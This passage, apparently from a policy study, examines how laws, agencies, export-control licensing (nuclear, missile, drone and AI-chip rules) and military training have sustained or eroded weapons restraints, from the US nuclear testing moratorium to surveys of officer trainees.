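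This procedure obliges any president who wants to test for technical reasons to contradict the government's own experts. It also gives thousands of scientists careers that do not depend on explosive testing. Critics on the left called the programme a bribe to the laboratories, which is roughly accurate and may be why it worked. But it did not win over the Senate. At the 1999 hearings, the laboratory directors would not promise that the new methods could replace testing indefinitely, and opponents used this to argue against the treaty.

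The moratorium met its most direct challenge on 29 October 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War (the Defense Department) to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that he had instructed the wrong department. The Energy Department tests warheads, which it does constantly without nuclear explosions, while the Pentagon tests missiles. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile launches, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle it. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests under discussion involved no nuclear explosion. Chayes and Chayes would recognize this pattern, in which officials deal with an unwelcome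 instruction by arguing over what it means.

Specialists also disputed the military case for resuming nuclear tests. The United States has tested far more than any other country, and those interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected a new round to mostly help other countries catch up. But Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told senators that Russia and China had tested secretly and that not testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat* (Mediafax), a Romanian summary of a March 2026 Reuters report. Both countries deny testing secretly, and some independent analysts doubt that they did. DiNanno did not rule out any kind of underground test, but said that nobody had decided what form a programme would take.

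In May 2026 Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the laboratory directors had again certified the stockpile without explosive tests. He said there was no technical need for such a test, although the president "may" have other reasons for one. Brandon Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, said that it conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. He has said that he opposes resuming explosive tests, and also that the decision belongs to the president. The source for this account is TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. TASS is a Russian state agency with an interest in the subject, but its report quotes public testimony.

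The most visible new experiment since the order has supported the moratorium. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests by others (NNSA, 2026). *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov repeated that Moscow would respond in kind to an American test and called it "too optimistic" to exclude a return to testing. A few days later Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

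Russia is a second example of a routine outlasting a legal commitment. It withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023 to match the United States. A month later it completed its share of the treaty's global network for detecting explosions. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organization, told Chernenko, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that all 32 Russian sites still send their data and that the planned network of 337 is more than 90 percent complete. Keeping the stations open costs Moscow little and gives it data on everyone else, so its continued participation is better evidence of the data's value than of loyalty to the treaty.

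### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

President John F. Kennedy and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) by statute in September 1961. Its supporters believed that arms control needed its own office because the State Department would always put relations with particular countries first and the Pentagon would always put weapons first. The director advised both the president and the secretary of state. The agency worked on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation that negotiated the ABM treaty and the first limits on strategic missiles.

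The agency's statute did not protect it from presidents or senators who disliked its work. After the 1972 agreements with Moscow, Senator Henry Jackson and other critics complained that the negotiators had given away too much. Most of the agency's senior officials were gone within about a year, and its budget fell by roughly a third. It kept its name and legal powers but had little influence for a while.

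The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was most useful when it dissented. In early 1993, much of the government was preparing to recommend using some of the fifteen nuclear tests that the law still allowed. According to a later account by Thomas Graham, then ACDA's acting director, the agency objected almost alone until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary agreed with it. President Clinton then extended the testing moratorium. Graham is not a neutral source on his own success, but once the secretary of state had taken a position, an official inside the State Department could not have argued for a different one to the White House.

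Helms wanted three foreign affairs agencies abolished and their work moved into the State Department, and he could use the chemical weapons treaty as leverage. In April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the treaty, Clinton announced that one of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), would go. Congress abolished ACDA, which had helped negotiate the treaty, in the same October 1998 spending law that contained the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. The agency closed on 1 April 1999, under divided government, when survival figures suggest that agencies are safer. But divided government also gives each side something to trade, and in this case Clinton traded the agency.

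The work of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) mostly continued after its staff moved to new bureaus at the State Department. The under secretary in charge of them formally kept the right to advise the president, but now worked for the secretary of state. John Bolton, who held the post from 2001, had long opposed most arms control treaties and took part in the withdrawal from the ABM treaty. The department merged two of the bureaus in 2005, and some experienced staff left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the department could not show that this merger had achieved its aims. An independent ACDA would probably not have saved the ABM treaty, since President George W. Bush could have appointed Bolton to run it. But closing the agency removed a place from which specialists could disagree with the State Department and still be heard.

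### What the cases share

In all the American cases, the government had largely given up the practice, or was about to, before anyone wrote a lasting rule against it. Congress voted to destroy the chemical stockpile before the Chemical Weapons Convention, Nixon renounced germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Cold War had ended when nuclear testing stopped. Downs and colleagues would expect this sequence. The cases therefore show more clearly how laws and agencies help a state keep a decision than how they get a reluctant government to make one.

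Supporters of the bans had to make concessions to opponents each time, and the concessions have lasted as well as the bans. McCain's tear-gas exception is still in force, chemical companies still have their warrant protections, and the laboratories still have their machines. Two of the statutes also passed inside spending bills that few members could risk opposing, much as atrocity offences entered national law inside new penal codes.

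The four cases are not independent. Helms's bargain links the chemical treaty to the end of ACDA, and ACDA influenced the test moratorium. All but Biopreparat come from the United States, which has strong courts and a legislature that can inspect the executive's files. The Soviet Union differed from it in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one institution. Having nuclear weapons also made chemical and biological weapons easier to give up. No American president since the 1990s has wanted those weapons back, so nobody knows whether the statutes would stop one who did. Only the test moratorium has faced a president who publicly called for testing to resume. It has held for the thirteen months since, although no statute requires it, and he could still end it with a clearer order.

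## Case histories of export controls

Officials have to enforce an export control every working day by checking sales and refusing some of them, whereas a government can keep a moratorium on nuclear tests by doing nothing. American agencies decide tens of thousands of licence applications a year, and each decision is a chance to apply the policy or relax it.

### From a list to a licence

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It is a voluntary arrangement, not a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), its 35 members share a list of goods and guidelines for judging exports. Category I includes complete systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least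 300 kilometres. Members should start from a "strong presumption to deny" such exports. They have more freedom with Category II, which covers less sensitive parts and many dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses).

Each member then writes the list into its own rules. In the United States, the Arms Export Control Act requires the secretary of state to list every MTCR item that the controls on dual-use goods don't already cover, and the Commerce Department regulates the dual-use items. A manufacturer's engineers compare their product's range or payload with the figures in these lists. If the product matches, the firm applies for a licence and names the buyer and the intended use. Commerce sends the applications it receives to the State, Defense and Energy departments. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee and can go as far as the president.

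The MTCR guidelines give reviewers six factors to weigh, including the buyer's own missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists could get the goods. For the more dangerous items, the buyer's government must promise not to copy, modify or resell them without permission. Officials may also inspect the buyer's premises. "Catch-all" rules require a licence even for unlisted goods when the government has warned the exporter that they may be meant for missiles. Members tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for a rejected buyer to get the goods from another member.

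Most people in this chain can do their jobs without any opinion about missile proliferation, and Chayes and Chayes's argument relies on this kind of habit. But the reviewers still have to make a final judgement, and a phrase like "strong presumption" gives their superiors plenty of room to tell them what to decide.

### Nuclear supply and the exception for India

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members sell nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under international inspection, known as safeguards, but it does not list the equipment. A committee of supplier governments, under the Swiss official Claude Zangger, began work on a list in 1971 and published it in 1974. In May of that year India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other governments then formed the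 Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published broader guidelines in 1978.

Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. It required countries without recognized nuclear-weapon status to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites, not only those that used American goods, before they could buy American reactors or fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, issues the export licences. The president can override a refusal, and the act gave Congress a way to block the override.

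The first big test of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 was over fuel for the Tarapur power station near Bombay, which the United States had promised in 1963 to supply. India refused to open all its nuclear sites to international inspection, and in May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against two shipments. President Jimmy Carter overrode the commission. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate let the fuel go by 48 votes to 46. The act did not prevent the exception, but it forced Carter to defend it in public, and he nearly lost. Two years later, Washington arranged for France to supply the fuel instead.

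The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. By 2005 President George W. Bush wanted closer relations with India, which still had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. In December 2006 Congress passed a law that let the president waive the 1978 rules for India alone. His administration had not asked for their repeal. Before he could use the waiver, India had to produce a plan to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and negotiate inspections of the civilian ones, and the Suppliers Group had to grant it an exemption. The waiver would end if India tested another weapon.

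In September 2008 the group's 45 governments agreed to the exemption by consensus, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out. Congress approved the cooperation agreement the next month. The condition still applied to every other country outside the treaty, including Pakistan and Israel. Making the exception had taken more than three years and two acts of Congress.

Defenders of the deal could say that India accepted more inspections than before. Critics replied that the exemption showed suppliers would waive the rule for a friend of a powerful member. China, which had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, later built two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an agreement from before it joined covered them. Other members doubted this claim but could not stop the construction. China might have built the reactors even without the Indian exemption, but the exemption left the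 United States in a poor position to object.

### How China built its licensing system

Chinese export controls were nearly non-existent in the early 1980s. *Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros 2005) traces their growth through nine overlapping stages, drawing on interviews with officials. Under the planned economy, the state let only a few companies trade abroad, so it had little need for a licensing system. Deng Xiaoping's reforms then left the nuclear and aerospace industries to find much of their own funding. They looked for foreign customers, and the nuclear ministry approved its own companies' sales.

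In 1982 China unwittingly supplied heavy water, which some reactors need, through a broker to the nuclear weapons programme of India, its main regional adversary. An office that checked end users might have caught that sale, but it would not have stopped China from giving Pakistan a nuclear weapon design in the same period. Medeiros regards that transfer as a policy decision, presumably made by China's most senior leaders. Licensing, like the criminal laws on chemical weapons, restrains companies more than governments.

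Until the mid-1990s, China controlled exports through internal orders that foreigners could not see. Its diplomats told American negotiators that a list of controlled goods existed but refused to show it to them. Treaties with detailed requirements brought faster change. The Chemical Weapons Convention spells out what members must do about exports, and China issued public regulations in 1995 and 1997 to prepare for ratifying it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is vaguer, and China had no public rules on nuclear equipment exports for five years after joining in 1992.

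Those rules followed the revelation in 1996 that a Chinese company had sold ring magnets to a Pakistani institute in the nuclear weapons programme. Chinese officials told Medeiros that the episode convinced them that internal controls were inadequate. China also stood to gain from a dormant 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which President Bill Clinton could activate only by certifying that China was not helping others to build nuclear weapons. China published nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee in October, days before a summit in Washington. It extended its controls to dual-use nuclear goods in June 1998.

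In 1997 China's Foreign Ministry opened an arms control department, with separate divisions for nuclear, chemical and biological, and conventional and missile issues, while the ministry as a whole was shrinking. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, by Gill and Medeiros, describes obstacles the ministry had faced. When China sold medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988, one part of the ministry had a draft of the MTCR guidelines while another was negotiating the sale. Officials at an army-linked arms exporter told diplomats that raising money for China's modernization came first. In 1998 a government reorganization abolished two of the bodies that handled export controls, leaving officials unsure who had taken over their work.

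American pressure had the most effect on China's nuclear trade with Iran, where Washington combined threats with an offer to activate the dormant nuclear cooperation agreement. China cancelled a uranium conversion plant and the sale of two power reactors, although Chinese officials later described the reactor sale as suspended. Pressure worked less well on missiles. In 1988 China promised to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, but then helped Iran make its own version, as well as a ballistic missile with a range of 180 kilometres, below the MTCR's limit. Medeiros adds that Beijing tied missile controls to American arms sales to Taiwan and published none until August 2002, which suggests that pressure can also delay controls.

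In a 1996 article, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether Chinese officials had changed their beliefs about arms control or only adapted their behaviour to new circumstances. He saw more adaptation than change in belief. Gill and Medeiros likewise found that leaders signed the nuclear test ban over the objections of weapons scientists and justified it by citing national interest and China's image. By 2005, however, Medeiros reported little debate in Beijing about whether stopping the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons served China's security. He still found doubts about stopping the spread of missiles.

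Enforcement was much weaker than the regulations. About eight to ten people handled controls on sensitive exports in the Commerce Ministry, which also promoted trade. They had no computerized record of past licences and often learned of illegal shipments from American or British intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* recounts that when China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, members could not agree to admit it. Lieggi (2010), in *From Proliferator to Model Citizen?*, found that the licensing staff had not grown in six years, though the government had announced penalties against three chemical exporters between 2006 and 2008.

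Some companies changed more than the ministry did. The United States sanctioned NORINCO, a large state-owned arms manufacturer, eight times between 2002 and 2005. NORINCO then built an internal compliance programme, brought in outside trainers and presented itself as a model for others. The firm valued the American market, which gave the United States leverage that it lacked over firms with no American business.

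Chinese licensing has since become permanent, and it now also serves purposes unrelated to weapons proliferation. China passed a general export control law in 2020, required licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023, and in April 2025 added several rare earths that foreign carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Beijing no longer needs American pressure to run a licensing system, because the system gives it leverage over other countries. Even so, it might stop refusing missile parts to Iran if relations with Washington collapsed.

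### Drones and the missile rules

The MTCR counts large drones as missiles, so the presumption against selling a Category I missile also covered the American Reaper. The rule predates armed drones of this kind. As other countries began to sell armed drones, American manufacturers lobbied for a change. From 2017 the United States proposed that its partners relax the rule for slower drones and revised the proposal several times to meet objections, but the partners did not adopt it.

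In July 2020 the first Trump administration unilaterally announced that it would treat some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). A Commerce Department regulation applied this change to the licensing of dual-use goods in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy. In January 2025, in its last weeks, it issued guidance that *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope 2025) describes as giving officials more flexibility to judge cases individually.

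The second Trump administration went further in September 2025. The State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. The United States remained in the MTCR, and the text of the common list did not change.

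The new reading has some merit. A Reaper returns to base and flies again, as an aircraft does, and RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that buyers would turn such drones into cruise missiles. But in 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that loosening the rule for drones could make it easier to loosen it for conventionally armed missiles. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, now argues for "more radical reform" and sees some spread of American missiles as desirable. A single commentary is not government policy, but Van Diepen's worry now looks less remote.

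The Indian exception and the drone policy both left the original rule in place, but the Indian exception needed far more consent. Congress and 45 governments had to agree to it because the restrictions were in a statute and in the rules of a group that decides by consensus. The presumption against drone sales was only a guideline, so an administration could change its practical effect by making an announcement and notifying congressional committees.

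### Chips and controls aimed at a rival

The Soviet Union helped write the nuclear suppliers' guidelines and applied them to its own exports. In the same years, Soviet buyers worked to get around CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had coordinated limits on their sales to the Soviet bloc since 1949. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company sold the Soviet navy's shipbuilders equipment that helped them make quieter submarine propellers.

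*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom for American controls on China. CoCom's lists tended to grow, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect, and the controls did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. CoCom lasted 45 years and ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Controls of this type can last a long time, but they depend on the rivalry continuing and on allies complying. The target has made no commitment to respect them and has a strong incentive to evade them.

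American controls on AI chips also define goods by performance. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for training AI systems and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, made slower versions that fell just under the limits, so the department rewrote the limits a year later. Controls of this kind normally lead sellers to redesign their products and regulators to revise the limits.

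In its last week the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers learned in training) of the most advanced AI models. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026 (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). A count of regulations in force during those eighteen months would have included a rule that was not enforced.

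Washington also loosened its limits on China through licensing. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip that the 2023 limits had kept out, in return for a share of the revenue. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes records from a House committee that list licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips from December to May, all marked "Approved, not shipped". *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (HeadTopics, 2026), a German summary, puts this at about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell. The head of the licensing bureau told the committee in July that very few had arrived, and China had at first blocked imports. The licences were therefore a large change in policy, but they probably affected China's supply of chips much less. In late November VOA, the US government's international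 broadcaster, reported that Washington was still allowing some H200 sales under licence.

While it approved those sales, the administration tightened another part of the controls. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or some other countries. TechCrunch estimates the threshold for rented computing power at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for some American companies.

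Firms must do much of the checking. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), written by the law firm Holland & Knight for its clients, explains that an exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the government presumes that the exporter knew a licence was necessary. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

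The administration also widened an existing rule by interpretation. Exporters already needed a licence to supply chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and some had taken this to mean only chips shipped to such a company. The Commerce Department now maintains that the phrase has always covered chips that such a company pays for or mainly uses remotely. It has advised firms that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Officials also used interpretation to loosen a control on drones, and neither change needed a vote in Congress.

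An administration can loosen chip controls or trade them for concessions without breaking a promise to China, because it has made none. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended some of its newest rare-earth controls. Chip firms keep pressing for looser controls, while some members of Congress from both parties want to be tougher on China. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block chip exports to China, a veto like the one the 1978 nuclear act created.

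If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI, American officials would already have some of the tools to enforce the agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a non-proliferation agreement that builds on chip controls. Few companies make the essential parts, and customer checks at data centres would help show who is using large amounts of computing power. The change would be harder for China, whose officials would have to enforce limits they have spent four years treating as a hostile act. They would also want proof that an American president could not relax the limits for American companies as easily as he had relaxed those on sales to China.

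## Surveys, experiments and archives from armed forces

A defence secretary can rewrite a military manual without anyone else's approval, so if doctrine survives a change of policy, officers' training is a likely reason. If training has persuaded officers to accept the rules, they can be expected to object to orders that break them and to follow them when nobody is checking. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in wartime archives, interviews with military lawyers and soldiers' answers to hypothetical dilemmas.

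### How the law of war reaches soldiers

Each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires its members to include the convention in their programmes of military instruction, in peace as well as in war. The United States ratified the conventions in 1955, and soldiers arriving in Vietnam received pocket cards with rules on how to treat civilians and prisoners. On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai. An Army inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers concluded that the soldiers had not been adequately instructed in the Geneva Conventions or the treatment of civilians.

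In November 1974 the Defense Department issued a directive that created its law-of-war programme. The directive told the services to train their members in the law according to their duties, and to report and investigate suspected violations. Because the directive is internal, the department has been able to rewrite it several times since without a vote in Congress.

Most soldiers never read a treaty. They learn what treaties require from courses and manuals, and in the field they follow rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops in a particular operation may use force. These orders are often stricter than the law. In Afghanistan, American commanders restricted air strikes on houses even where the law would have allowed them, because civilian deaths turned villages against foreign troops.

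Uniformed lawyers, called judge advocates in the United States, help draft these rules, review plans for operations and sit in the command centres where officers approve air strikes. The armed forces also have new weapons reviewed for legality, and a separate directive covers autonomous weapons.

For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), the law professor Laura Dickinson interviewed judge advocates who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Drawing on research into corporate compliance offices, she asked when lawyers can influence commanders who want to act against their advice. She concluded that lawyers are most effective when they work closely with the troops, believe in the law they advise on, answer to their own legal hierarchy and have some say over rewards or punishments. A lawyer who visits from headquarters for a day lacks the commander's trust, and one who depends entirely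 on the commander for promotion may find it hard to say no.

Interviews with judge advocates are good evidence of how legal advice works, because the lawyers were present when it was given, but much weaker evidence of how often it works. Judge advocates have reason to think well of their own influence, and Dickinson had no comparable units without lawyers. A lawyer can also help a commander find a legal argument for something the commander had already decided to do.

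In early 2003, when the government was reinterpreting the rules on prisoners, senior lawyers from all four services objected in writing to interrogation methods that a Pentagon working group was considering. The group's final report mostly followed the Justice Department's view instead. In 2004 Congress forbade Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, but that law did not stop the defence secretary from dismissing the top Army and Air Force lawyers in February 2025.

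### Which rules held in the Second World War

Soldiers learn how to fight from more than their training. Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) looked at three restraints that governments discussed between the world wars, on submarine attacks, the bombing of cities and poison gas. All the main powers knew about them, but only the restraint on gas held between those powers in the Second World War.

Legro compared two explanations. If the strength of the rule matters most, states should keep rules that are precise, long established and widely accepted. If organizational culture matters most, a state should keep a rule that fits its armed forces' settled ideas about how to win and break one that does not. Legro judged those ideas from pre-war plans, manuals and exercises. If he had inferred them from wartime conduct, culture would always have appeared to explain that conduct.

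The submarine rules were at least as clear as the ban on gas. By 1936 the major naval powers had accepted that, with few exceptions, a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. Germany accepted this too, but its submarine officers had prepared for a war against shipping, and by August 1940 it had declared that it would sink ships around Britain without warning. The Royal Navy thought of war at sea mainly as a contest between battle fleets, had little interest in using submarines against merchant ships, and kept to the rules for longer.

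No binding treaty specifically limited bombing from the air. The leaders of Britain's Royal Air Force had long argued that attacking an enemy's industry and morale from the air could win a war, and they used this argument to justify a separate air force. The German air force had trained more to support armies on the ground, though it also bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam. Legro's account helps explain why Britain was so ready to begin attacking targets inside German cities in May 1940.

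Most armies disliked gas because it drifted, slowed their own troops and required special units. Their reluctance mattered in July 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London and Winston Churchill asked his planners to consider using gas against Germany. The planners advised against it, and he gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Counts of breaches leave out dropped plans like this one.

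The planners also warned that Germany would retaliate with gas, a reason that has little to do with culture. The lack of a deterrent explains why Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, since neither victim could retaliate with gas. But deterrence does not explain why gas was treated differently from bombing, because Britain and Germany could also retaliate against each other's cities, and both did.

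The American submarine war is harder for Legro to explain. Before 1941 the US Navy had trained its submarine captains mainly to attack warships, so its culture favoured restraint. Yet on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping. Japan depended on imported oil and food, and the advantage of cutting off those imports outweighed both the rule against such attacks and the habits of the service, which later replaced many captains for being too cautious. At Nuremberg, the tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had run Germany's submarine campaign, had broken the submarine rules. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had waged the same kind of war.

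Law and culture are also hard to separate. The 1925 ban on using gas, and the public revulsion behind it, gave officers a reason to spend money and training time on other weapons. By 1939 few of them wanted to rely on gas, perhaps partly because of the ban. If so, a rule has most of its effect in the years before a war, while armed forces are deciding what to buy and practise. By that reasoning, a limit on military AI would be much easier to keep in a service that had not yet built its doctrine around the forbidden system.

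### Teaching rules or teaching values

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, used to try to influence soldiers mainly by making the law better known. Its approach changed with *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard, which put more weight on the pressure to obey orders and conform to the group. Their sources included Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

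If soldiers mostly do as their superiors and comrades do, persuading each soldier is less useful than getting the right orders issued. The ICRC therefore urged armed forces to write the law into doctrine, train troops in it and punish breaches, a policy it called the integration approach. The 2004 study also advised the ICRC to present the law as a legal and political matter rather than a moral one, on the grounds that people's values shift with their reasons for fighting.

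Fourteen years later, the ICRC's second study, Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War*, kept the first half of this advice and dropped much of the second. Terry and McQuinn agree that writing the law into doctrine, training and discipline increases restraint in centrally organized forces. But they conclude that teaching the law together with the values behind it works better than teaching the law alone, and that restraint lasts longer when soldiers have made those values their own. Their evidence on state armies came from surveys and interviews in which 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers responded to hypothetical scenarios. Soldiers also learn from their comrades, so a sergeant's jokes about prisoners can undo classroom training in the law.

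The concern about values in the 2004 study still applies, because an army can build a strong professional identity that leaves out restraint. Soldiers who follow the US Army's Warrior Ethos promise to put the mission first, never to accept defeat, never to quit and never to leave a fallen comrade. None of these promises mentions civilians or prisoners, although the Army's separate list of values includes doing what is legally and morally right. The soldiers most loyal to their comrades may also be the least willing to report them for crimes.

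It is hard to establish why an armed force held back in a particular case. In April 2017 three armed groups fought over Kodok, a town in South Sudan, and looted everything except the hospital. The ICRC had evacuated the staff and patients, padlocked the wooden doors and sent messages to commanders asking them to spare it. When ICRC staff returned, the padlocks were still in place. Terry and McQuinn do not claim this as a success for persuasion, because the fighters had looted the ICRC's own compound, the same approach had failed to protect hospitals elsewhere, and further analysis suggested that commanders had wanted to keep the population from leaving.

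### Officer trainees and the combatant's trilemma

Few soldiers object in principle to protecting civilians, but they disagree about how much to give up for it. Bell (2021), in *Combatant Socialization and Norms of Restraint*, calls this choice the "combatant's trilemma", because protecting civilians competes with military advantage and with force protection, the safety of one's own troops. If a platoon comes under fire from a house where a family may be sheltering, it can call in an air strike that might kill the family, storm the house at much greater risk to itself, or withdraw and let the gunmen escape.

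The US Army trains officers in several ways. Cadets at the Military Academy at West Point live in a military institution for four years. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School takes about three months. All three teach the same norms, but West Point spends far more hours on them, which allows a comparison. Bell surveyed 1,126 trainees across the three programmes, some at the start of their training and others at the end.

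In one question, trainees had to say whether they would risk the safety of members of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. New trainees in ROTC, Officer Candidate School and West Point were ambivalent or put their own troops first. Those finishing ROTC and Officer Candidate School answered much as the beginners did, but those finishing West Point were clearly more willing to accept the risk and, on balance, put civilians ahead of their own troops. The shorter programmes did have an effect when the choice was between civilians and a military objective. So a modest amount of training may persuade future officers to give up some military advantage to protect civilians, but it seems to take much more before they will accept danger to their own soldiers.

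Civilian university students gave similar answers at the beginning and end of their degrees, so growing up and going to college don't explain the change. However, Bell compared different people at the start and end of training. Cadets who dropped out of West Point appear only among the beginners, and some of them may have left because they disliked what the academy taught. West Point also differs from the other programmes in almost everything, including who applies, and Bell counts instruction in law, ethics and military justice as a single package, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lessons on the law.

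Training also leaves some political differences in place. Bell, Gift and Monten surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions who were about to become officers, and compared cohorts to see what training changed. Cadets who leaned Democratic generally gave civilian protection more weight than those who leaned Republican, and the gap partly persisted after sustained training. Bell, Gift and Monten explain the gap with Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that liberals judge mostly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give a lot of weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

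Officers' politics therefore also influence how firmly an army holds to its rules. A limit that soldiers saw as one party's policy might lose support among officers who favour the other, even if the manual required it. The gap in these surveys concerns how much weight cadets give to civilians when values conflict, and it does not show that either group would break the law.

Brooks, Robinson and Urben found a related pattern in *What Makes a Military Professional?*, a survey of West Point cadets about professional norms such as staying out of party politics. Cadets endorsed the norms in general but applied them selectively. The survey covered relations between officers and politicians, not the treatment of civilians, but the result suggests caution about measuring training by asking soldiers whether they agree with a principle.

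### When two norms conflict

Soldiers also learn to obey, and an order may conflict with another rule they have been taught. In April 1979 Liberia's president, William Tolbert, ordered soldiers to fire on crowds protesting against a proposed rise in rice prices. More than 40 people died. The United States had been training Liberia's army for 18 years, and wanted it to both respect human rights and obey civilian leaders.

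After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States rebuilt the army from nothing. Its contractors added weeks of instruction on the laws of war and human rights, and told recruits to follow only legal orders. Joyce (2021), in *Mixed Messages*, tested how soldiers in this army respond when two of these lessons conflict. In December 2017 a survey firm interviewed 270 soldiers, about 15 percent of the force, whom Joyce had selected at random from unit rosters.

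Roughly half of the soldiers heard a story in which protests follow a tariff increase, the police are managing them, and the president orders the army in anyway, but the commander refuses. Liberian officers who had helped write the scenario considered the order clearly illegal. The other soldiers answered a question about peacekeeping instead. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 4, how far they agreed that the army should put the people's security above the government's.

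American policy assumes that soldiers in this position will choose the people. Those who heard the story were less willing to do so, by nearly a quarter of a point, or about a twelfth of the scale. They were also about twice as likely to answer that it did not matter as long as the army did its job and stuck together. Joyce treats this result cautiously because the two groups had differently worded questions. The story had no clear effect on support for democracy.

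Her explanation is that when two norms clash, both look negotiable, so soldiers fall back on the unity of the army. Alternatively, the story may have made a vague principle concrete. It is easy to agree that people come before governments, but it takes more conviction after picturing a general defying the president. Some soldiers may simply have disapproved of the commander.

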